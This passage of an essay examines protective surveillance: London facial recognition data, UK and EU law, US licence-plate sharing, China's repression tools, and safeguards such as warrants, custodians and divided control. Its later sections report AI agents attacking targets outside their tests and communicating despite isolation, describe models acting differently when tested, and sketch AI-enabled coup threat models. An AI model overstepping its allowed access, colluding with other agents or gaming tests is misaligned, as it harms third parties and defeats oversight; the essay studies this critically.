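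The figures count faces, so a commuter who passes twice appears twice. The force treats about 40 of the 2026 alerts as correct without having confirmed them. Nobody can count the wanted people the software missed. A correct alert means only that the person is on the list, and about half of the alerts led to no arrest.

The railway trial suggests that precision depends partly on where and how police use the software. At the Met's alert rate, the trial's half a million faces would have produced about 300 alerts. It produced one, which was wrong, and cost more than £320,000. Commuters may include fewer wanted people than shoppers in Croydon, or the force may have used a much shorter watchlist.

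More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The Met also cites a case, reported by The Straits Times, in which the cameras identified a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. These are protective benefits, though most of the arrests were for something else.

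The cameras' effect on crime is less clear. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tried cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. They scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from a year earlier. Without figures from a similar area that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of this fall the cameras caused.

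### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the ten people the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

The sample is small, but the second claim is doubtful. Black people make up about 13.5% of Londoners. If they had made up the same share of passers-by, and the software had treated everyone alike, the chance of eight or more black people among ten false alerts would have been about four in a million. Even if they had made up 40% of passers-by, the chance would have been only about 1.2%. The result would not be statistically significant by the usual standard only if about half of the faces scanned belonged to black people. That is possible in some places where the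 Met uses the software, but it seems unlikely for three million faces across the city.

A significant racial imbalance in false matches could arise because the software is worse at recognizing black faces, or because black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, which gives a black passer-by more faces to be mistaken for. The difference matters little to the person officers stop, but it determines whether the remedy is better software or a different watchlist.

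The National Physical Laboratory found that black volunteers received significantly more false alerts at thresholds of 0.58 and below. At 0.64 it recorded no false alerts. The Met relies on this study as evidence of fairness, but a test that produces no errors can't show whether errors would affect some groups more than others. The 2026 log, with 13 more false alerts, could help answer that question if it gave the ethnicity of the people concerned.

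The Met says that it has never arrested anybody because of a false alert, and that it spoke to the people it wrongly stopped that year for less than five minutes. Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, had a worse experience in February 2024. According to SE Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Officers are supposed to correct the software's mistakes, but these officers gave more weight to the alert than to the documents.

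### Bridges, and the law that Britain has promised

South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras covered Ed Bridges while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017, and again at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had used facial recognition unlawfully. Its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. Its privacy assessment was inadequate, and it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

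Bridges lost on proportionality. The court thought the effect on him was negligible and would not multiply it by the number of other people scanned. This is reasonable if the only harm is a momentary comparison that leaves no trace, but it overlooks a harm that comes from scale. A police force that can find anybody, anywhere, has a power over the whole population that can't be seen by considering one scan at a time.

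The ruling permits live facial recognition under sufficiently tight rules, but each police force writes its own. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology and lost in the High Court in April 2026. The following month, the Met used it for the first time at a protest, an anti-immigration march in central London.

The government has since promised legislation. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the law will require independent testing for bias, and deployments will have to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, though only in extreme cases. The details are due in a Police Reform Bill. Britain's biometrics commissioner,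 William Webster, wants to know before the bill reaches Parliament which rules will be in the law itself and which in a code of practice. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that he also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money.

His question about the code matters because a minister can usually revise a code more easily than an Act. Big Brother Watch complains that codes offer little legal accountability when police break them. In Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, twelve campaign groups propose stricter terms. A judge or independent body would authorize each deployment, and police would have to explain why they expected the person they were looking for to be there. These terms would end the practice of taking a list of 18,000 people to a shopping street, so the police would lose most of the arrests in the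 table.

Police use of facial recognition is expanding ahead of the law. In January the government announced an increase from 10 facial recognition vans to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. The Met's watchlists grew from about 16,800 people in early January to about 18,500 in early September. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for British police, now wants a national watchlist of serious offenders. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, he gives the sensible example of a football match between London and Manchester teams, where London's police know only who is wanted in London. He adds that including people from Devon or Scotland would be disproportionate. But a national list would make it very easy to include them.

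Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government also plans to use the technology for "general immigration enforcement". Most breaches of immigration law hurt nobody physically. A woman without legal status whose husband beats her might well avoid a station where the cameras could identify her, so using the technology this way could leave her less protected.

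### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act allows

The European Union, by contrast, began with a ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find someone suspected of a listed offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

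Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the individual they are looking for, within limits of time and place. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, when police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything. Police may use these exceptions only if their member state's law provides for them, and that law may be stricter.

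These conditions would rule out most of what the Met does. For example, a sex offender who is obeying his court order is not a suspect, but the Met uses its cameras to look for him. The drawback is that police in the EU will miss some wanted men whom police in London would have arrested.

The ban in Article 5 also has gaps. It does not apply to systems used solely for national security, and police who search recorded footage face milder rules. Nor does it cover cameras that detect guns without identifying anybody, which seems right as long as nobody later adds face recognition.

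### From stolen cars to immigration raids

American licence-plate readers show how a surveillance system can be put to new uses without adding cameras. The largest network belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells its cameras to towns and police forces mainly as a way to recover stolen cars and solve crimes. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle and record the plate, time and place. A police force can let other forces search its records and may search theirs in return, so a town that agreed to watch its own roads can end up supplying data to thousands of distant forces.

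In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of search records that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. Each nationwide search is also recorded in the logs of the forces whose cameras it covers, so Danville's log included searches by police across the country. The reporters found that between June 2024 and May 2025, state and local police made more than 4,000 searches on behalf of federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE", the initials of the federal immigration agency. ICE had no formal contract with Flock.

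Illinois law forbids sharing this data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 the state's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, said an audit had found that Flock let federal border officials see Illinois data. The company then paused its trials with federal agencies. In October the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that at least eight police forces in Washington state had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol that year. It also found signs that the Border Patrol had searched the cameras of other forces that had not knowingly agreed.

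Police also ran searches unrelated to immigration. On 9 May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, according to the officer's note, had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records published later showed that his office had opened a "death investigation" into the abortion. EFF examined 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests.

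Four thousand immigration searches is a small share of millions, and most of the others were probably for ordinary crimes. The true number may be higher, since many officers typed only "investigation" or something equally vague as the reason. More importantly, town councils had approved the cameras for local crime. Sharing changed what the cameras were used for, and many councils learned of it from reporters.

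### Whether being watched changes lawful behaviour

People who feel watched may stop doing legal things, such as attending a protest or visiting a clinic. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not do.

Jonathon Penney (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Views fell by about a fifth, and Penney found no comparable fall in other groups of articles. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so this is good evidence that surveillance can discourage lawful behaviour. But the readers had learned of secret monitoring by intelligence agencies, which may frighten people more than a marked surveillance van.

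Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment in which some participants were reminded that the government monitors online activity before they read about American air strikes. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, those who believed most others disagreed with them became less willing to give their opinion. An experiment like this can show what caused the change, but this one measured only what people said they would do, on one topic, right after the reminder.

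The longest-term evidence comes from East Germany. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties in which the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers for administrative reasons. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other less, earned less and started fewer businesses. The Stasi also ruined careers and imprisoned people, so the study measures the combined effect of surveillance and punishment. It is therefore a good guide to what may happen if a government uses cameras against its critics, as the Chinese authorities did in Xinjiang, but not to the effects of cameras that delete their data.

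Most of the evidence about facial recognition itself comes from surveys. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel reported that 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it, but some of them would surely go anyway. Because the Met's vans move from place to place, they would allow a better test. If the force chose the days at random and someone else counted pedestrians on days with and without a van, the difference would show how many people the cameras keep away. There seems to be no published study of this kind, although it would be cheap.

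### Limits that an operator can and cannot undo

Every safeguard against over-broad surveillance gives up some protection, and some safeguards are much easier to remove than others.

The simplest way to confine surveillance to protection is to sense nothing until somebody raises an alarm. The drones at Deltona wait in closed boxes, so they cannot film pupils on an ordinary day. However, they also detect nothing themselves, and are no help to a victim who can't reach an alarm. The limit is fairly durable, because people would notice if the drones began to patrol. Switching cameras off is a less durable limit. The Met activates its fixed cameras in Croydon only when officers are present, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. But the cameras stay on the street in between, and a change of policy could keep them running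 all night.

A gunshot sensor has to listen before there is an alarm, but its designer can limit surveillance by having the device analyse the sound itself and send out only an alert. A camera can do the same with video. Nobody then holds recordings of conversations in the corridor or can follow one pupil from camera to camera. But the computer inside a camera is usually weaker than one in a data centre, so it may miss more attacks. The alert also arrives without the pictures that a human reviewer needs. Sending a few seconds of video with each alert would provide them with little loss of privacy.

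Most such devices accept software updates, so the operator could make them start sending out everything at any time. A stronger design connects the sensor through a radio link that can carry a short alert but is far too slow for video or speech. Someone would have to physically modify every sensor to remove that limit.

Keeping data only briefly limits what anyone can search later. The Met immediately deletes the face template of a passer-by who matches nobody, and the British Transport Police delete images from alerts within 24 hours. But the British Transport Police keep ordinary camera footage for 31 days, and police can run face recognition on recordings too. Deleting the template therefore protects people much less than it appears to if the video is kept.

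Deletion also destroys evidence. A rape victim may need weeks before she can face the police, and by then the footage of the man who followed her could be gone. An operator can lengthen the retention period at any time, but it can't recover footage it has already deleted, so the change doesn't undo the protection people already had. The greater danger may be that operators fail to delete data when they should. Merseyside Police have avoided facial recognition partly because they hold some 300,000 custody photographs that they should already have deleted, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

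Where an operator does keep data, the law can require a warrant for each search. A judge would have asked the Texas sheriff's office what crime it was investigating before it searched the country for one woman. Warrants take time, so there should be an exception for emergencies, such as a kidnapper driving away with a child, with a judge reviewing the search the next day. Warrants also prevent searches based on hunches, a few of which would have been right. The operator can't repeal a warrant requirement by itself, but it can ignore one if the data sit on its own computers and nothing stops an officer from typing in a name.

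Separate custody deals with that weakness. A body outside the police holds the data, or one of two keys needed to decrypt them, and releases only what a warrant covers. The police lose time if the custodian is slow, and could lose the evidence if the custodian loses its key. They could get round the arrangement only with the custodian's help or a change in the law, so the choice of custodian is critical. Flock held the data of thousands of towns on its own servers, but it had little reason to refuse the police because it was also selling them access. A court or a data protection authority would be a better choice, and cryptographic audit could help outsiders check its work.

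### Searching a network without exposing everyone in it

The safeguards above restrict what an operator collects or may search. In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth, Wu and Yaroslavtsev (2016) designed a way to search a whole network of people for dangerous ones while limiting what the results reveal about everyone else.

Their model divides the network into targets, such as members of a terrorist group, and protected people. The searcher starts with one known target. It can find out whether anyone else is a target only by examining that person, for instance through surveillance or a background check, and each examination takes substantial resources.

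1. The searcher examines the known target's contacts, then the contacts of each new target it finds, until it has found everyone whom a chain of targets connects to the first.
2. To find a separate group, it gives each unexamined person a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share.
3. It adds random noise to every score. The noise is large enough to hide the most that any one protected person's links could change a score.
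4. It examines people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a new target, then returns to the first step.
5. It stops after finding a set number of groups or using up its budget, and takes action only against confirmed targets.

The noise matters because an arrest can reveal information about other people. Suppose the police arrest Carl because he shares seven contacts with a known terrorist, and one of the seven is Dana, who has done nothing wrong. An outsider who knew how the search worked and who the other six contacts were could infer that Dana knows both men. With enough noise, the police might easily have examined Carl at the same point even if Dana had known neither man, so the outsider could infer very little about her from his arrest.

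The method defines this precisely, using an adaptation of a standard called differential privacy. If two networks differ only in the links of one protected person, the probability of any particular result in one network can be at most e^ε times its probability in the other, where the operator chooses the number ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%.

The first step uses none of this allowance, because whether two targets know each other does not depend on any protected person's links. Each jump to a new group uses some of it. Five jumps at 0.1 each add up to 0.5, and the probabilities may then differ by up to about 65%. Privacy therefore weakens as the search finds more separate groups, regardless of their size. In trials on networks of film actors and scientific co-authors, with invented groups of targets, the private search still found many of the targets,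 though the noise made it less efficient.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a real police force would struggle to meet. Examinations have to be accurate, and they have to stay secret, since neighbours who see officers searching Dana's flat will suspect her. The targets must also have links that lead from one group to another, which a terrorist network may have but a lone attacker who tells nobody anything does not.

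More seriously, the method protects people like Dana from outsiders but not from the police, who still hold the map of everyone's contacts and may examine her in secret. Targets receive no protection, so whoever defines "target" decides who has any privacy. A government that classed journalists as targets could run the same algorithm, and the mathematical guarantee would still hold for everyone else.

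The protection lost is modest by comparison. Noise sends the searcher to some of the wrong people first, which wastes money and could give a real plotter a few more days. But the operator can remove the safeguard by raising one number, ε. At an ε of 10, one result could be about 22,000 times as likely in one network as in the other, and the noise would hide almost nothing. Someone who saw only the resulting arrests could not tell that the setting had changed.

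## Preventing misuse by those who control the system

Most limits on surveillance last only as long as the operator wants to keep them. Governments have the most power to turn a protective system against the people it covers, and China provides the best evidence of what happens when a government does this. Companies, abusive partners and intruders can also misuse these systems, and AI agents have begun to exceed their instructions.

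### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) tested whether face recognition helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest. It compared 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. From almost three million contracts, it picked out those that police and other security agencies had signed with face-recognition companies. Local agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest rose.

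It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because agencies bought most where they expected trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if face recognition caused protests. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They predicted the amount of unrest in each place using 18 weather measures and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more face recognition.

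An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in agencies' past AI purchases reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combination of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that well-run places both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

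The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, but meets it once the researchers account for differences in population. The events also come from news reports on a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues answer that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from other sources. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

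The study can't show whether the police arrested the organizers or people stayed at home because they expected to be recognized. Either way, the technology discouraged other events as well as riots, such as demands for aid and threats of a boycott, and the results were similar for each type of event.

### What the Xinjiang platform flags

The authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, have gone much further. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data about people and flags some of them for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse engineered it to learn what instructions officials received.

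Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* lists behaviours that a police app in Xinjiang treated as suspicious, including using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to somebody else, and avoiding the front door. The app also flagged 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, and prompted officers to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number. The government justified this surveillance as a defence against terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered attacks, such as the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital. But many of the listed behaviours, perhaps most, had no clear connection with terrorism.

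People could be confined to their home or district, barred from public places, or sent to a camp, depending on how the platform rated them. This is coercive control, and nobody could avoid it by behaving well, because the platform collected data on everyone in the region.

Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so its analysis shows what officials were told to look for but not how often they acted on it. The "China Cables", leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, include a bulletin with figures for one week in June 2017. In that week the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to what they called "education and training".

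### The people a ruler needs

Even with surveillance systems in Xinjiang, officials still had to knock on doors and fill in forms. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and must borrow the rest from the people he oppresses, who can refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for coup plotters in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days.

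But refusal often fails. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders sent their soldiers in. Computers can also make refusal harder long before they replace anyone. The Xinjiang app scores officials on how well they do their tasks and lets supervisors track them, so a policeman who quietly skips a visit risks a bad score.

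Automated enforcement would go further by removing the need for police officers. An early sign of this comes from China, where Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired significantly fewer people a year after buying face recognition, with a larger share of the new recruits in desk jobs.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many soldiers, officials and employees to go along with them, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic makes the request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary published by the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

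*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and that loyalty could spread if the model helped build its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, build weapons and attack computer networks. No such coup has taken place, so the report argues from incentives and capabilities and does not show how likely one is. A national fleet of armed police machines under one command might be able to overthrow a government, while a school's pepper-gel drones could not.

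The forum post *Near-Term Risk* pointed out around 2013 that drones, unlike soldiers, can't mutiny. One reader replied that soldiers also rape, torture and take trophies on their own initiative, which a drone will not do, and that a drone's orders can be recorded. Another answered that soldiers commit such crimes mostly against people they regard as the enemy, and are harder to turn on their own countrymen. The Beijing massacre suggests that it can still be done. Both sides have a point, since replacing soldiers with machines removes both the cruelty and the mercy that soldiers show without orders.

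The loss of human refusal is more dangerous when the machines replacing people all run the same model. Suppose that a governor orders 50 officers to fire on a crowd, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. If he instead has 50 machines running the same model, with a 10% chance that its training makes it refuse, all 50 will probably make the same choice, so the chance that they all obey is about 90%. Real officers watch each other and often act together, which narrows the difference. But one officer's refusal can encourage others to refuse, and identical machines have no dissenter to follow. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably refused such orders would refuse them on every machine.

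### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can also refuse to allow certain uses. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Officials said they did not want to use it for either of the excluded purposes, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy.

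Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly rejected the demand on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the government may lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful purpose" would therefore permit much of what Anthropic feared.

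The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted lawful use but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. After criticism, it announced tighter wording on surveillance.

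Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stand. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. These preliminary rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies while the cases continued. Neither ruling settled whether a government may punish a supplier for insisting on such terms.

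The dispute shows that a company can suffer serious harm for refusing a government and still not keep the technology from it, because a competitor may agree to provide it the same day. It also raises the question of who should have the power to refuse. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company able to withhold a protective system from a government could do so for worse reasons. Kolt warns that developers could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. A company's published principles are a weak guard against that. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that Claude's constitution is a tool for training a model and does not bind Anthropic or make it legally liable. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized model could follow different rules.

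### Partners with the password

Most people who use a security device to control somebody are ordinary people rather than generals or executives. In 2014 the American broadcaster NPR surveyed more than 70 domestic violence shelters, and 85% said they were helping victims whose abusers had tracked them by GPS. In 2022 the news site Motherboard obtained 150 police reports that mentioned AirTags, Apple's coin-sized trackers for keys and bags. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police after her phone warned her that somebody else's AirTag was tracking her. Half of these women suspected a particular man, such as a husband, a former partner or a boss. Neither source measures how common such tracking is, because shelters see people who are already in danger and many victims never find the device.

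Abusers can use home devices to control their partners as well as track them. In 2018, Nellie Bowles of The New York Times reported on women whose partners, some of whom no longer lived with them, changed the front door code, switched off the air conditioning or rang the doorbell when nobody was there. Some of the women said they felt they were going mad. A protective system that can lock doors and sound sirens would give such a man more ways to control his partner.

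*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018) draws on accounts from 89 survivors of abuse and professionals who help them. Many of the abusers needed no technical skill. They knew the password, or had bought the phone and set up the account themselves, and then used the product's ordinary features. Security that keeps strangers out does not stop an abuser whom the system recognizes as its owner.

Police officers can misuse surveillance systems to track their own current or former partners. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that a police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, had used his town's licence-plate cameras to search for his former girlfriend's car 164 times. He had lawful access to the network, which recorded every search, but the records did not stop him during the months he was following her.

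A security system could show every adult in the household a record of who has viewed a camera or changed a lock, and let each of them end other people's access. This would help many couples, but a violent man will notice that he has lost access. A better model is the Safe Connections Act of 2022, an American law that requires phone companies to separate a survivor's line from the abuser's account at her request, normally within two business days. A security company could offer a similar process, with trained staff deciding who keeps control of the system. They would sometimes decide wrongly, because an abuser can also claim to be the victim.

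### Intruders

An intruder who gets into a protective system can watch through it, disable it or give it commands. The first two have already happened. In 2021 hackers gained access to about 150,000 cameras made by Verkada, including some in schools, hospitals and jails. In January 2017, days before a presidential inauguration, criminals disabled the recorders for about two thirds of the police surveillance cameras in Washington. EFF expects hackers to try to break into armed police robots, and fears that foreign governments or organized criminals could aim them at innocent people.

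There seems to be no public case of anyone hijacking an armed police machine, which is unsurprising because so few exist. But the danger grows with central control. An intruder at a company that serves a thousand schools may reach all of them, while a bribed guard can betray only one building. The most useful precaution is to ensure that no outside message alone can trigger the use of force. For example, a weapon could require someone in the building to turn a physical key. That would slow down the remote pilots at Deltona, so it suits a police robot in a siege better than a drone in a corridor.

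### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

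Other developers have had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during tests the company had set up wrongly. In September, The Next Web reported on simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyberattack safeguards for the test.

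All of these agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, often with explicit instructions to attack something, so the figures are weak evidence of how often software that controls a school's doors would misbehave. The way the agents were scored is more relevant, because an agent rewarded for a result may take unauthorized steps to get it, even without any wish for power. A protective system judged by how many attacks it detects would score better if it could use the cameras next door, and better still if it could read pupils' messages. Giving it no connection to either is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to use them.

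### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, especially when the agents carry out government functions. It warns that without such a design, an agent that faithfully obeys its user could become an "AI henchman", willing to commit crimes for him. The risk of prison gives human officials one reason to refuse criminal orders, but software cannot be imprisoned, so its developers have to build in the refusal beforehand.

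Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can make it do so more often. He is less hopeful about very capable agents, which might break the law in ways that people can't detect. Models also often recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result may not predict how they behave in actual use. Kolt considers agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, because agents that treat it as a list of penalties to avoid will look for loopholes. No one yet knows whether a model can be trained to have that attitude.

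A simpler way to get around a law-following machine is to give it false information. Force against a crowd may be lawful if people in the crowd are about to kill someone, and an operator who controls the cameras and incident reports can falsify them to show such a threat. Soldiers can be deceived in the same way, but a soldier at the scene can see that the crowd is peaceful.

Someone also has to make sure the model keeps refusing abusive orders. A government that holds its own copy can retrain it to comply, and ordinary testing might miss a secret loyalty to a particular person or group, a risk that Davidson and colleagues describe. They recommend that independent experts audit models for such loyalties and that developers' rules forbid help with coups, including coups by the developers' own leaders.

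A law-following machine would obey even an oppressive law. Until August 2019, Saudi law required a woman to have a male guardian's permission to travel abroad, and a government app called Absher let the guardian give or withdraw it from his phone. A law-following airport system would have stopped a woman fleeing a violent husband more reliably than a border guard, who might have let her through.

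It is less clear whether a system that strictly followed the law would have refused to take part in the practices in Xinjiang. It might have, since many of them, and perhaps all, appear to break Chinese law, according to Human Rights Watch. But China has no independent courts to rule them illegal, and its terrorism laws are vague enough for officials to apply to almost anything. In practice, the system would rely on the interpretation of the people it was supposed to restrain.

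Anthropic's constitution tries to avoid this trap by making Claude's refusal depend on legitimacy as well as legality. Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also notes that laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, or may change to encourage them, and that Claude can support checks on power that no law requires. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that the document doesn't mention human rights by name, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That is a pity, because the declaration would give a model a published standard that no single government can amend.

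An AI system that judges its own government's legitimacy is also dangerous because it could make the same mistake in every police station at once. Anthropic limits this danger by having its model, Claude, prioritize human oversight of AI over its other values. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not sabotage its operators or resist being switched off. This limit seems right. If a system wrongly refuses to clear a square, the police can still send officers, who can judge the order for themselves. The result would be hard to undo if the system wrongly decided to defend the square.

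A protective system should also refuse only specific uses, because one that shut down entirely under a bad government would no longer protect people from ordinary stabbings. The system could keep locking doors against gunmen while refusing, regardless of the law, to fire on unarmed crowds or single people out by religion. The makers would have to publish the list of refused uses before selling the system, and some governments would then buy from another supplier.

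### Dividing control

A designer can require several people or bodies to agree before the system does anything dangerous, rather than relying on the system's judgement. Suppose three bodies behave independently, and each has a 10% chance of becoming willing to misuse the system over some years and a 2% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. The chances of misuse and of being unable to act in an emergency then depend on how many of the three must approve.

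| Approvals required | Chance that misuse becomes possible | Chance that a justified use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only body there is | 10% | 2% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.9% |

Requiring approval from two of the three bodies prevents more misuse than relying on a single body, and blocks fewer justified uses. Requiring all three gives the best protection against misuse, but would block about one justified use in 17. These figures are invented, and they matter less than the assumption that the bodies decide independently. If one minister appoints the heads of all three, the chance of misuse could return to about 10%, however many of them must approve.

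Dividing control among several bodies also slows decisions, so it would not work during a shooting. But a police force, a court and an elected council could jointly approve any change to what the system is allowed to do, such as adding face recognition or a new weapon. Such changes can nearly always wait a week, and misuse by governments mostly starts with them.

Operators tend to resist sharing control of their systems. In the late 1990s, William Binney and colleagues at the US National Security Agency built ThinThread, a prototype that kept data about Americans encrypted unless a judge found grounds to decrypt it. The agency would have had to share control with judges, and it dropped the project even though the technology was available. Binney has since said that the agency reused parts of his work without the privacy protections.

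Under an oppressive law, every keyholder may approve a request for data, either because they think it is right or because the law requires it. The Dutch population register is the standard warning about such records. Before the Second World War, officials recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and after the invasion of 1940 the German occupiers used the records to find Jews. In March 1943 members of the resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only part of it. A modern custodian could do better if it were allowed to delete its decryption key when, for example, a government dissolved the courts. The police would then lose real evidence, and a frightened custodian might act too soon. But the power to destroy data is safer to grant than the power to read it, because destroying data can't be used to persecute anyone.

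### Systems that watch one another

A more ambitious proposal is to have several protective systems, run by separate bodies, that look for attacks and also monitor each other. Eric Drexler discussed automated defences of this general kind, which he called "active shields", in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In the version meant to prevent tyranny, designers would assume that any of the systems could be misused, and would make the others strong enough together to stop one that used force without good reason. Nobody would have to find an incorruptible operator, because rival operators would restrain each other.

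The scheme works best against misuse that others can see. A city council's camera can film a police drone ramming a peaceful marcher, but it can't detect a police analyst secretly reading that marcher's file. To catch the analyst, the council would have to inspect the police system itself, and its inspectors could then misuse what they found. Cryptographic proofs that a system has released only what its rules allow might eventually help, but nobody has built them into a working system on this scale.

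Watchers that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and they may cooperate with each other. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were supposed to be separate, and about 500 agents took no part, but the attack still happened. Using watchers with separate models, makers and communication lines would reduce the danger, but it would be expensive.

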